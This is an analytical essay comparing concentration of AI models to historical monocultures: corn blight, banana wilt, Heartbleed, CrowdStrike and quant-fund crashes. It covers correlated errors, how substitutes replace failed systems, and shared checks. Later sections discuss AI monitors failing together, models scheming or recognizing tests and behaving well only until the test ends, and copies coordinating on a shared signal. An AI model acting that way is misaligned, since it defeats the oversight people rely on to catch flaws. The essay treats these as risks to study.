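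Every agent in the example is right about the value, and none copies another. Buying from ten different AI companies wouldn't help if all ten models traded this way. Making smaller trades or trading at different times would help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* makes the related argument that, for one kind of joint movement, separating the environments in which agents interact helps more than varying the underlying models. That argument assumes that one of its parameters rises when markets are under stress, which no experiment has tested.

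Mixing models could even make a market less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of six-agent markets over fifty periods, cites earlier research in which differences between traders' strategies caused instability. For example, one group may bet that a rising price will keep rising while another bets that it will fall back, and the balance between the two can keep shifting. A regulator would therefore need to know how different models trade together before requiring firms to use different ones.

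### How alike copies of one system behave

Two copies of the same language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Their answers also differ when the copies have different instructions or have processed different text earlier in a task.

This randomness makes a single copy hard to predict, but a large group is still predictable. Suppose a piece of news gives each copy of a trading agent a 90% chance of selling. If 1,000 copies choose separately, between 870 and 930 of them will almost always sell. The differences between copies average out, like the errors specific to each farm in Belgaid's model, while the shared tendency to sell remains.

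Randomness is more useful when only one copy has to get something right. If a model randomly misses a particular mistake in a contract 30% of the time, ten copies will all miss it about six times in a million. But if the model always misses the mistake, ten copies are no better than one.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that copies may act together without all acting alike. One incident isn't enough to tell how much the agents influenced one another. If each agent decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, roughly 650 to 750 would join almost every time. If the agents mostly followed one another, nearly all of them might join one time and hardly any the next. Preventing agents from communicating would reduce the risk in the second case but make little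 difference in the first.

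## Recovery by replacing what failed

When many copies of the same thing fail together, people usually recover by substitution, which means replacing the failed variety, version or model with another. American farmers gave up corn with Texas cytoplasm, the fruit companies gave up the Gros Michel banana, and website owners installed a corrected version of OpenSSL. The replacement may become the new monoculture.

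Suppose every household on the street with ten identical boilers buys the same new model, with a wider drainpipe. Frost will no longer shut the boilers down, but the next hidden weakness could still affect all ten. If half the households instead bought one new model and half another, a flaw in either model would leave five houses warm.

Diversity limits how many units fail, and substitution limits how long they are out of action. Suppose harm is the share of users affected multiplied by the number of days. A flaw that stops everyone for one day does 1 unit of harm, and a flaw that stops one of four equal suppliers for ten days does 2.5. A monoculture with fast repairs can therefore do better than a diverse market with slow ones. This calculation doesn't apply if the damage is permanent, as it was for people whose disks the Witty worm had overwritten, or if harm grows faster than the number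 of users affected.

### What a replacement requires

Substitution works only under certain conditions:

- Somebody identifies the cause, or at least learns which units are safe.
- A substitute exists that doesn't have the same weakness.
- Producers can supply enough of it before the losses become too large.
- Users can switch to it without rebuilding everything around it.
- The people and tools needed for the repair are still working.

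To recover, the boiler street needs a heating engineer who notices the frozen drainpipes and isn't stuck at home because of the same frost. It also needs a shop that has ten boilers of another design that fit the existing pipes. Missing any one of these conditions can delay the whole recovery.

### The corn seasons of 1971 and 1972

Corn met most of these conditions unusually well. Pataky reports that by late summer 1970, while the blight was still spreading, plant pathologists had used experiments to identify its cause and a potential solution, seed with normal cytoplasm.

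Seed companies still had normal versions of their inbred lines because pollen from those plants was needed to produce more seed of the sterile Texas versions. They could go back to detasseling by hand, which required no new technology. Farmers could plant the resulting seed with the same machines and sell the grain to the same buyers.

Switching to resistant seed was slow because seed takes a season to grow. Forecasts suggested there would be enough for only about half the 1971 crop, but Bauer reports that growers outside the deep South planted 5% to 20% more of it than expected. A relatively large share went to Illinois, Indiana, eastern Iowa and Missouri, where the blight had been severe in 1970. The most heavily infected areas in 1971 had little Texas corn, so the resistant seed seems to have gone largely where it was most useful.

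The new seed did not end the disease immediately, although corn yields in 1971 were the highest on record. Much of the crop still had Texas cytoplasm, and the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt, so it was present earlier than in 1970. In late August, about 55% of the corn acreage there had slight or mild infection, and about 5% was severely infected.

By a rough estimate, the new seed alone would not have prevented a serious epidemic if the weather had been the same as in 1970. If losses were proportional to the share of Texas corn, as they were in the Georgia trial of mixed seed, reducing that share from 87.5% to 50% would have cut the national loss from 15% to about 9%.

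Bauer calls the weather "the single most important factor" in the mild outcome. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks earlier than normal, so in many areas the corn was nearly mature before the infection became significant. A cool, dry midsummer then slowed the fungus and helped the ears develop. The 1971 season therefore doesn't prove that substitution can work within a year.

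The following season, 1972, is better evidence. The change to normal cytoplasm was in place by then, after one cycle of seed production, and Pataky reports an average yield 10% higher than ever before. Good weather could also have contributed to that record. The stronger reason to credit the new seed is that normal corn doesn't make the protein that race T's toxin acts on, so another wet summer couldn't have caused the same kind of epidemic.

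Farmers replaced one monoculture with another that had a much longer record of safety, so the crop's cytoplasm did not become more diverse. A complete return to one normal type would have reduced the effective number of cytoplasms from about 1.3 to 1.

### From Gros Michel to Cavendish

A resistant banana also existed long before the fruit companies adopted it, but they put off the switch for decades while they still had disease-free land for Gros Michel. Dita and colleagues describe the eventual switch as highly successful, though costly. Cavendish now accounts for 99% of banana exports.

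Replacing Gros Michel with a fully resistant variety left the industry less prepared for the next epidemic, because research on Fusarium wilt then practically stopped in most countries. When tropical race 4 (TR4) began killing Cavendish, most of the available advice rested on the limited research done during the race 1 epidemics.

Dita and colleagues also think that Cavendish's resistance to race 1 encouraged a belief that only resistant varieties can control the wilt. But Brazilian growers profit from Prata bananas, which are susceptible, by combining the plants' partial resistance with careful growing methods. An industry that expects to replace each variety that fails has less reason to learn such methods, and it may need them if the next substitute is late.

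### How far tropical race 4 has spread

*Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas* (Rouard, Blomme and colleagues, 2026) counts 23 countries with confirmed cases of the TR4 fungus. ABC Color's *Ecuador confirma un segundo caso de Fusarium en finca bananera* (2026), published a few months later, gives 26. Four of the countries are in South America. The fungus reached Colombia and Peru first, then Venezuela in 2023 and Ecuador in 2025.

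Ecuador matters most to the trade because it supplies more than a quarter of the world's exported bananas. FreshPlaza's *Ecuador confirms TR4 on banana farm in El Oro* reports that the country had run surveillance and prevention programs for more than a decade before laboratory tests confirmed TR4 on a commercial farm near the Peruvian border. *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan* (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that the plant health agency confirmed a second case on a neighboring property in July 2026. Inspectors had found the sick plant during routine monitoring, which included drones.

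Agualongo Cruz (2026) reports in *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* that both outbreaks were still being monitored in late September. After a year, there are only two known cases, on neighboring land, which suggests that containment has slowed the disease. But infected plants can look healthy while the fungus establishes itself in the soil, so the disease could have spread further than is known.

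Other countries have lost far more. Gert Kema, a scientific consultant to a banana-breeding project, says in FreshPlaza's *We want to develop new varieties that diversify production* that countries like the Philippines have already lost about half their banana acreage. *Optimization of a CRISPR-Cas9 in vitro protocol for targeting the SIX9 gene* (Villao, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that TR4 will affect about 17% of the world's banana land by 2040, which would mean losing 36 million tons of production. A resistant variety or better containment could keep the damage below that projection.

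Some growers have moved instead of changing varieties. As TR4 reduced Cavendish production in southern China, large-scale production expanded in Vietnam and neighboring countries, according to *The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4*. Vietnam's banana output rose from 1.8 million tons in 2012 to 2.5 million in 2022, and most of its banana exports go to China. Like the fruit companies' earlier moves to new land, this maintains the supply of bananas without solving the disease problem, and Vietnam already has TR4.

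### What could replace Cavendish

Taiwan has the longest experience with partial substitutes. After TR4 struck there in 1967, researchers collected shoots from plants that seemed less affected, grew thousands of plantlets from them, and tested these in contaminated soil. According to *Banana threat* (Lee, 2026), farmers first planted one of the survivors for harvest in 1992, 25 years after the disease appeared.

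Taiwan now has several such variants of Cavendish, with claimed resistance of up to 80% or 90%. Rouard and colleagues describe the Taiwanese clones more cautiously, as partly resistant or tolerant. More than 80% of Taiwan's banana farms still have TR4 in their soil, so these plants have let farmers live with the fungus but not get rid of it.

Partially resistant varieties can also put other growers at risk. FreshPlaza's *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets* includes a warning that Zhongre No. 1, a resistant Chinese variety, can still become infected and spread the fungus. A farmer who plants it may save his own crop while increasing the risk to a neighbor who still grows ordinary Cavendish.

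Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), the two countries' food regulator, has approved a genetically modified Cavendish called QCAV-4 for eating, and a separate Australian regulator has licensed it for commercial growing. But it isn't on sale. According to FSANZ's *A1274 Food derived from disease resistant banana line QCAV 4*, the university that developed it has no immediate plans to sell it in Australia, where growers are keeping the disease under control. Countries with worse outbreaks would have more use for it, but growers there would need approval from their own regulators and from the countries that buy their fruit.

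The exporter Chiquita and the Dutch plant-research company KeyGene are breeding another candidate, Yelloway One, and testing it in fields in the Philippines and Indonesia. They hope to have varieties ready for commercial growing by the end of the decade. In October 2026 they also announced a fully fertile Cavendish breeding line, in Chiquita's *Yellowdish, The Fertile Cavendish Breeding Line* (2026). If it works, breeders could cross Cavendish with resistant bananas much more easily. These are the companies' own claims, and breeders would still have to develop a marketable banana from the line.

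Resistant bananas are not rare. Rouard and colleagues selected 37 from the world's largest banana collection, which has more than 1,700 samples. They found published TR4 tests on only about a tenth of the collection, so many more samples could be resistant. But nine of the 37 are wild plants, and many of the others are cooking bananas or local varieties that couldn't simply replace Cavendish in supermarkets.

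Resistance tests also give inconsistent results. One plantain in the collection was resistant in the Philippines and highly resistant in China but susceptible in India. In one Chinese study, 37% of the types tested did worse in the field than in pots. These differences are a reason to try a replacement in several places before planting it everywhere.

Chiquita's sustainability director says that new varieties must match Cavendish's consistent quality, flavor and shelf life. KeyGene talks about diversifying production, but the project's ultimate goal is a resistant replacement for Cavendish that fits existing supply chains. If one variety meets that goal better than the others, exporters will have the same commercial reasons to plant it almost everywhere as they had for Gros Michel and Cavendish.

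### Patches, certificates and crashed computers

Software is much easier to replace than a banana variety, because a corrected version costs almost nothing to copy. OpenSSL's developers released one on the day they announced Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues found that websites installed it quickly at first, but patching leveled off after about two weeks. Almost two months after the announcement, about 3% of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

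Besides installing the patch, site owners needed a new certificate based on a new key, because an outsider might have copied the site's private key, the secret number that lets it prove its identity, before the patch. Among the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so fewer than 9% had both a new certificate and a new key. Sites that had patched in the first two days may have been more careful.

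Some owners apparently didn't know that their systems were vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues warned the operators of some vulnerable machines and compared them with operators they had not yet warned. The warnings raised the rate of patching by nearly half, even though they didn't make the patch any cheaper or easier to install.

Log4j was harder to replace because many organizations couldn't tell which of their products contained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

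In the CrowdStrike outage, the faulty update also disabled the means of repair. By the time the company withdrew the update, many computers had crashed and couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If a disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organizations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

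CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage. That was fast given that technicians often had to repair machines one at a time, but far longer than the 78 minutes for which the faulty update was available. Correcting the file didn't immediately restore the services that relied on those machines. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

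In each of these cases, most users kept the same product and installed a version that fixed the known flaw, which left the monoculture in place. Even a new product can inherit old flaws. After Heartbleed, programmers at OpenBSD and Google started their own versions of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL and BoringSSL. Both began with OpenSSL's code, including any undiscovered flaws in the parts they kept.

### Swapping one AI model for another

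AI models are easy to replace in some kinds of failure and hard in others. If a provider has an outage, the customer needs only another working model, and the cause hardly matters. A program can often switch models after a small change to its settings.

The substitute also needs enough computing capacity. If OpenAI's service stopped and all its users moved elsewhere, the remaining companies would have to handle more than twice their usual traffic. The figures below are calculated from each company's share of web visits in August 2026, assuming that everyone who loses a service switches to another.

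| Company whose service fails | Share of visits | Traffic at the other companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% | 2.2 times normal |
| Google | 26.5% | 1.4 times normal |
| Anthropic | 9% | 1.1 times normal |

The calculation is rough, because web visits are a poor measure of computing load and many people would wait for their usual service to come back. But it shows that the largest provider is the hardest to replace, even if its rivals' models are just as good. Copying a model is easy, but installing the chips to run it for another few hundred million people may take months or years.

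Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 survey of 100 technology executives found that switching models was becoming harder as companies built agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions and safety checks to one model, and another model can respond differently to the same instructions. The developers who moved to Xiaomi's models within two months in 2026 show that switching can also be quick, but it was probably easier for them because they used a service that offered many models.

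Switching to an older version of the same model may take less adjustment than switching to a competitor's model. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use Anthropic's other models, and farmers likewise went back to a kind of corn that breeders already knew. This option is available only as long as the provider keeps old versions running.

Open models, which anyone can download, give customers a substitute that no provider can withdraw. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. A lag that short would be acceptable for most work in an emergency. But the gap could be larger on particular tasks, and a company would still need hardware to run the model or another company to run it.

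Switching models is less reliable when the problem is a mistake in the model's answers. Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine models. The second model will then also get about 45% of the first model's errors wrong. Replacing the first model with the second fixes only about 55% of those errors and introduces about as many new ones.

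The substitute might also have been trained on the failed model's outputs, in which case it could have the same weakness. The customer can try to find out by giving the substitute the inputs that caused the original failure. For simple failures this takes minutes, whereas testing a new banana variety takes years. But the customer has to know which inputs those were, and if it relies on the failed model to check its work, it may not have noticed the failure.

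Passing such a test shows only that the substitute is safe from the old trigger, as Cavendish was from race 1.

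## The argument from these precedents to AI, premise by premise

People who cite the corn blight or the Slammer worm as a warning about AI are usually relying on an argument with five premises, though few of them spell it out:

1. A few models do much of the work.
2. These models share weaknesses.
3. One trigger can reach many of them before anyone reacts.
4. The systems meant to catch the failure share it.
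5. No sound substitute is ready in time.

If all five premises are true, a single cause could disable or corrupt much of what people do with AI, and the damage would last. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together about a 33% chance. But a failure can still be serious if some of the premises are false. Concentration, shared weaknesses and speed mostly determine how much fails at once, and failed checks and missing substitutes make the failure last longer.

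### The premises in the earlier failures

| Failure | A few things did much of the work | Shared weakness | Too fast to stop | Checks failed too | Substitute missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn blight, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Gros Michel banana | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slammer, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
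| Quant funds, August 2007 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Crisis of 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. The corn blight took six months to cross the country, but farmers couldn't replant mid-season. In August 2007 the funds' risk limits, which were meant to protect them, probably added to the selling.

No case has a clear yes in every column. The CrowdStrike outage and the 2008 financial crisis come closest. In both, the shared component was a safeguard, namely a security program at CrowdStrike and credit ratings in 2008.

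Every case involved a shared weakness, but a list of famous failures leaves out the monocultures that haven't failed, such as Czech barley with Mlo resistance.

### How much depends on a few models

The market for AI models is about as concentrated as one with three equal providers, or slightly fewer. High training costs help keep it that way. Most organizations rent a model because training a leading one costs far more than running another copy. A company that trains its own has good reason to repeat a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive.

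Customers adapt rented models to their own tasks, which adds some variety. A bank's document checker and a school's tutoring service have different instructions and perhaps different further training. But adaptation may not remove a weakness in the underlying model, just as corn breeders could change a hybrid's nuclear genes without changing its cytoplasm.

The premise is therefore true of the work that AI does, but much weaker as a claim about work in general. Corn with Texas cytoplasm made up nearly the whole crop, whereas most organizations could probably operate for a week without their AI models, with some disruption. That may change as they give AI more tasks and lose the staff who used to do them.

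### How far the models share weaknesses

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, including in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

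Correlated forecast errors are less worrying than they sound. A forecast's error is the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be perfectly correlated, though neither has made a mistake. Good human forecasters would also be surprised by many of the same events. Jo and colleagues point out that, in general, whether there is "too much" agreement depends on a baseline, and forecasting needs a baseline more than most tasks do.

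Cohen and colleagues cite research on "model multiplicity", which found that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Companies could therefore build more varied models without making them less accurate, at least for tasks like these.

Copies of the same product can differ enough to limit how far an attack spreads. Schneier points out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, patches and settings. Customers of a hosted AI model have less of this accidental protection because, although they write different instructions, they all use the same trained model, and its owner can change it for all of them at once.

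So the models share enough weaknesses that a second model is a much poorer backup than an independent one would be. But they don't share every weakness. Even among the six open models trained on the same two teachers' outputs, one attack was usually not enough to break them all.

### Harm on an ordinary day

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing a model can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Where it does, the argument doesn't depend on a triggering event. A small version of their mathematical model shows how this harm arises.

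Suppose three job candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm has a private ranking, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the ranking's likelihood. Both can also use a shared ranking, in which each such pair divides the likelihood by 2.15. The shared ranking is slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private one.

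| Average value of a firm's hire | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, their hires average 1.233, less than the 1.241 they would average if both kept their private rankings. The first hire improves from 1.429 to 1.466, but the second falls from 1.054 to 1.000 because the second firm gets no new opinion about the remaining candidates.

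The loss in this example is only 0.7%, and a slightly better shared ranking would remove it. If every wrong pair divided the likelihood by 2.25, both firms would gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan find a loss of about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Larger losses are possible in theory, but under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also note that such losses could be hard to notice, since no shock draws attention to them.

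### Whether the defense of monoculture covers sudden failures

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against several objections, mostly in hiring. (Manish Raghavan co-wrote both papers.) The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, suppose three candidates compete for two jobs and are ranked at random. If the employers share a ranking, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, or a third. If each employer makes its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also a third.

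They concede that separate algorithms can pick better candidates because together they use more information. But a shared algorithm could combine all that information. In their simulations, the quality of 1,000 candidates had a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimate of it had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates did best. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst.

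Their model of learning over time is less favorable to monoculture. If a good candidate has bad luck early on, a shared algorithm may stop recommending that person, leaving its mistake undetected, whereas separate algorithms provide several chances to detect it. Pooling the information removed this disadvantage too. In a simulated hiring market, firms that shared a combined algorithm hired better people over time than firms with separate ones, and both arrangements identified the best candidates about equally well. Hedden and Raghavan doubt, however, that anyone could always build such a combined algorithm in practice.

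This is a strong reply to claims about ordinary hiring, but it doesn't cover a sudden common-mode failure. Two firms can't hire the same person for full-time jobs, so even firms with identical rankings have to make different choices. Failures have no such limit, and ten hospitals that use one model can all lose it in the same minute. Hedden and Raghavan recognize the difference when they discuss film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor and a strict monoculture probably would exclude more people.

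Combining models also helps less when their errors are correlated. Averaging nine independent estimates would cut the typical error in the simulation from 0.5 to 0.17. At a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine language models, the error would fall only to 0.34. A combined algorithm is also still one system, so if every firm rents it from the same company, a bad update reaches them all.

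Their other argument is that competition rewards firms for using different information. That is true when the difference is profitable now, but a company that keeps a second model in case of a failure that has never happened pays extra every year. AI agents may also be slower than people to take advantage of being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models stayed as similar as before.

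*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market and suggests that competition can correct some of this over time. The AI agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but prices, capacities and ratings then responded to their choices. Whether the consensus lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the models. This is reassuring about slow harms, such as too much business going to one carrier, but one day of agreement may be enough to cause a sudden failure.

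### How quickly a failure could spread

A change by the provider, such as a faulty update or a shutdown ordered by a government, can reach all its customers almost at once. News can also reach thousands of trading agents within seconds. An outside attacker usually has a harder task, because the attacker must send something harmful to each target, and the company that runs the model may notice the pattern and block it. So the premise is true of provider changes and news, but doubtful for outside attacks.

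The speed of software also helps with repair. Seed companies needed a growing season to replace Texas corn, while an AI company can restore an earlier version of its model within hours. Failures in hosted AI should therefore tend to be more sudden but shorter than crop failures. Open models are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A fast repair helps only after somebody notices the problem. Blighted corn had tan spots on its leaves, and a crashed computer is hard to miss, but a model with flawed judgment keeps producing fluent answers. Suppose banks use one model for 100,000 loan decisions a day, and it wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. If nobody discovers the flaw for 30 days, the banks will have wrongly turned away 3,000 people. They might restore the old model in an hour and still need months to find those people.

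### Whether the checks would fail too

AI models already grade, monitor and test other AI models, which has no parallel in the corn precedent. Suppose a company runs three tests for dangerous behavior, and each misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it one time in 1,000. But suppose the tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and every test misses. Even if the misses are otherwise independent at 10% each, all three tests miss about 5.1% of the time. Adding more tests based on the same theory can't reduce that below 5%.

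*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this problem in safety research by AI agents. The agents may share training data, architecture and even weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Several papers may assume the same theory of how agents behave. Anyone who treats those papers as independent evidence will underestimate the chance of scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing other aims. If a later agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

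Using several safety techniques doesn't necessarily prevent a shared failure, because the techniques could fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this possibility for techniques meant to make models behave as intended. It covers only a sample of them and describes its analysis as exploratory, so it is still unclear how much protection the techniques provide together.

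People can catch errors that models share if their own blind spots are different, though *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that human reviewers have biases in common too. This premise is most plausible where companies let models check one another and few people look at the results. The comparison with CrowdStrike and the rating agencies is also most useful there, because customers and investors had relied on those firms' checks instead of doing their own.

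### Whether a substitute would be ready

This premise is usually false for an ordinary outage because other models exist, although the largest provider's rivals might not have enough computers to serve all its customers. The premise is more plausible for a flaw in a model's judgment, since the alternatives may have the same flaw.

Seed companies could return to normal cytoplasm because their production method required them to keep normal plants. AI companies have no comparable need to keep a model that was trained differently. They may keep older versions, but those could already have the same flaw, and a company that uses its current model to help build the next one may pass the flaw on.

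### One strong system or several weaker ones

Schneier repeats Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. The value of this advice depends on whether the goal requires every system to hold or only one. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls these the "weakest link" and "best shot" cases. In a third case, reliability depends on everyone's total effort.

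Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and each has an independent 4% chance a year of letting thieves copy it. All five companies must prevent theft to keep the models out of criminal hands. Now suppose a hospital needs only one working model for a job, and has five that can each do it, each unavailable 4% of the time.

| Goal | Chance of failure with one model | Chance of failure with five |
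|---|---|---|
| No model is stolen (every system must hold) | 4% | 18.5% |
| At least one model is working (one must hold) | 4% | One in 10 million |

A single company might also reduce the 4% risk of theft by spending more on security than any of the five could. So someone mainly worried about theft or misuse may reasonably want fewer models, while someone worried about outages, or about having no sound model left to investigate a bad one, should want more.

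*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by the research group Forethought, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. A single project might be easier to protect because it would have less surface area to attack. Forethought still considers it very unclear whether centralizing would be good overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

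### Shared flaws and coordinated action

Unlike a corn plant, an AI model can work toward a goal over many steps, and the goal may not be one its makers intended. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over, whereas anyone could reveal Texas corn's weakness by exposing it to race T.

The claim that AI models will act together needs more evidence than the claim that they share a flaw. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each misbehave on one random day a year. That would produce about 27 incidents a day, which would be harmful but would also give people a warning and many chances to investigate. To act at the same moment, the copies would need a common signal or a way to communicate.

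They would also need compatible goals. Two copies of a chess program can play against each other, and being identical doesn't make either help the other win. Copies of a trading agent that work for rival firms are in a similar position. A joint plan may also require different agents to do different things, and the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues suggest that this could be difficult for language models.

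Similar models may be good at guessing what their copies will do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites research in which groups of interacting language models settled on shared conventions without direction. AI agents can therefore coordinate, but evidence that they make correlated mistakes isn't evidence that they will coordinate.

Models could do great harm without coordinating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can spread through institutions and technical systems without any AI directing them. But it says anyone who claims that a single action could set off such a cascade must explain what the action is, how the failure would spread, and which barriers would have to fail. Most comparisons with crop failures or computer worms leave out at least one of these.

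In the most worrying case, many copies of an AI model share a harmful aim and wait for the same signal to act. The scattered early incidents that usually give warning might then never occur. Nothing in the history of crops, computer worms or funds resembles this, so the precedents provide no evidence for or against it.

### Two readings of the record

On an optimistic reading, losses were partial and people repaired most of the damage. American farmers lost about 15% of one corn harvest, the banana trade survived the loss of the Gros Michel variety, and nearly all of CrowdStrike's installations were back online in ten days. The 2008 financial crisis did far more lasting damage, but leverage and bad loans caused much of it. None of these systems collapsed permanently, and software is easier to change than corn or bananas.

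On the pessimistic reading, these repairs relied on people the failure had not affected. The blight didn't impair the plant pathologists who identified its cause. Technicians could walk up to a crashed computer and delete the faulty file by hand. In August 2007 some investors still had the money to buy what the funds were selling, and in 2008 governments could rescue banks that other banks would no longer lend to. The CrowdStrike failure did hinder some repairs, because the recovery keys customers needed were on servers that had also crashed. AI models now write software, search it for flaws and evaluate other models, so a weakness they share could affect both the systems that need repair and the repair itself.

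The pessimistic reading is consistent with the optimist's facts and offers a reason for them. If it is right, the good record should continue as long as enough people can diagnose and fix a failed model without relying on it or on others with the same flaw. Most organizations probably still have enough such people. A company could check by planting a harmless fault in one of its systems, switching off its AI models for a day, and seeing whether the staff can find the fault.
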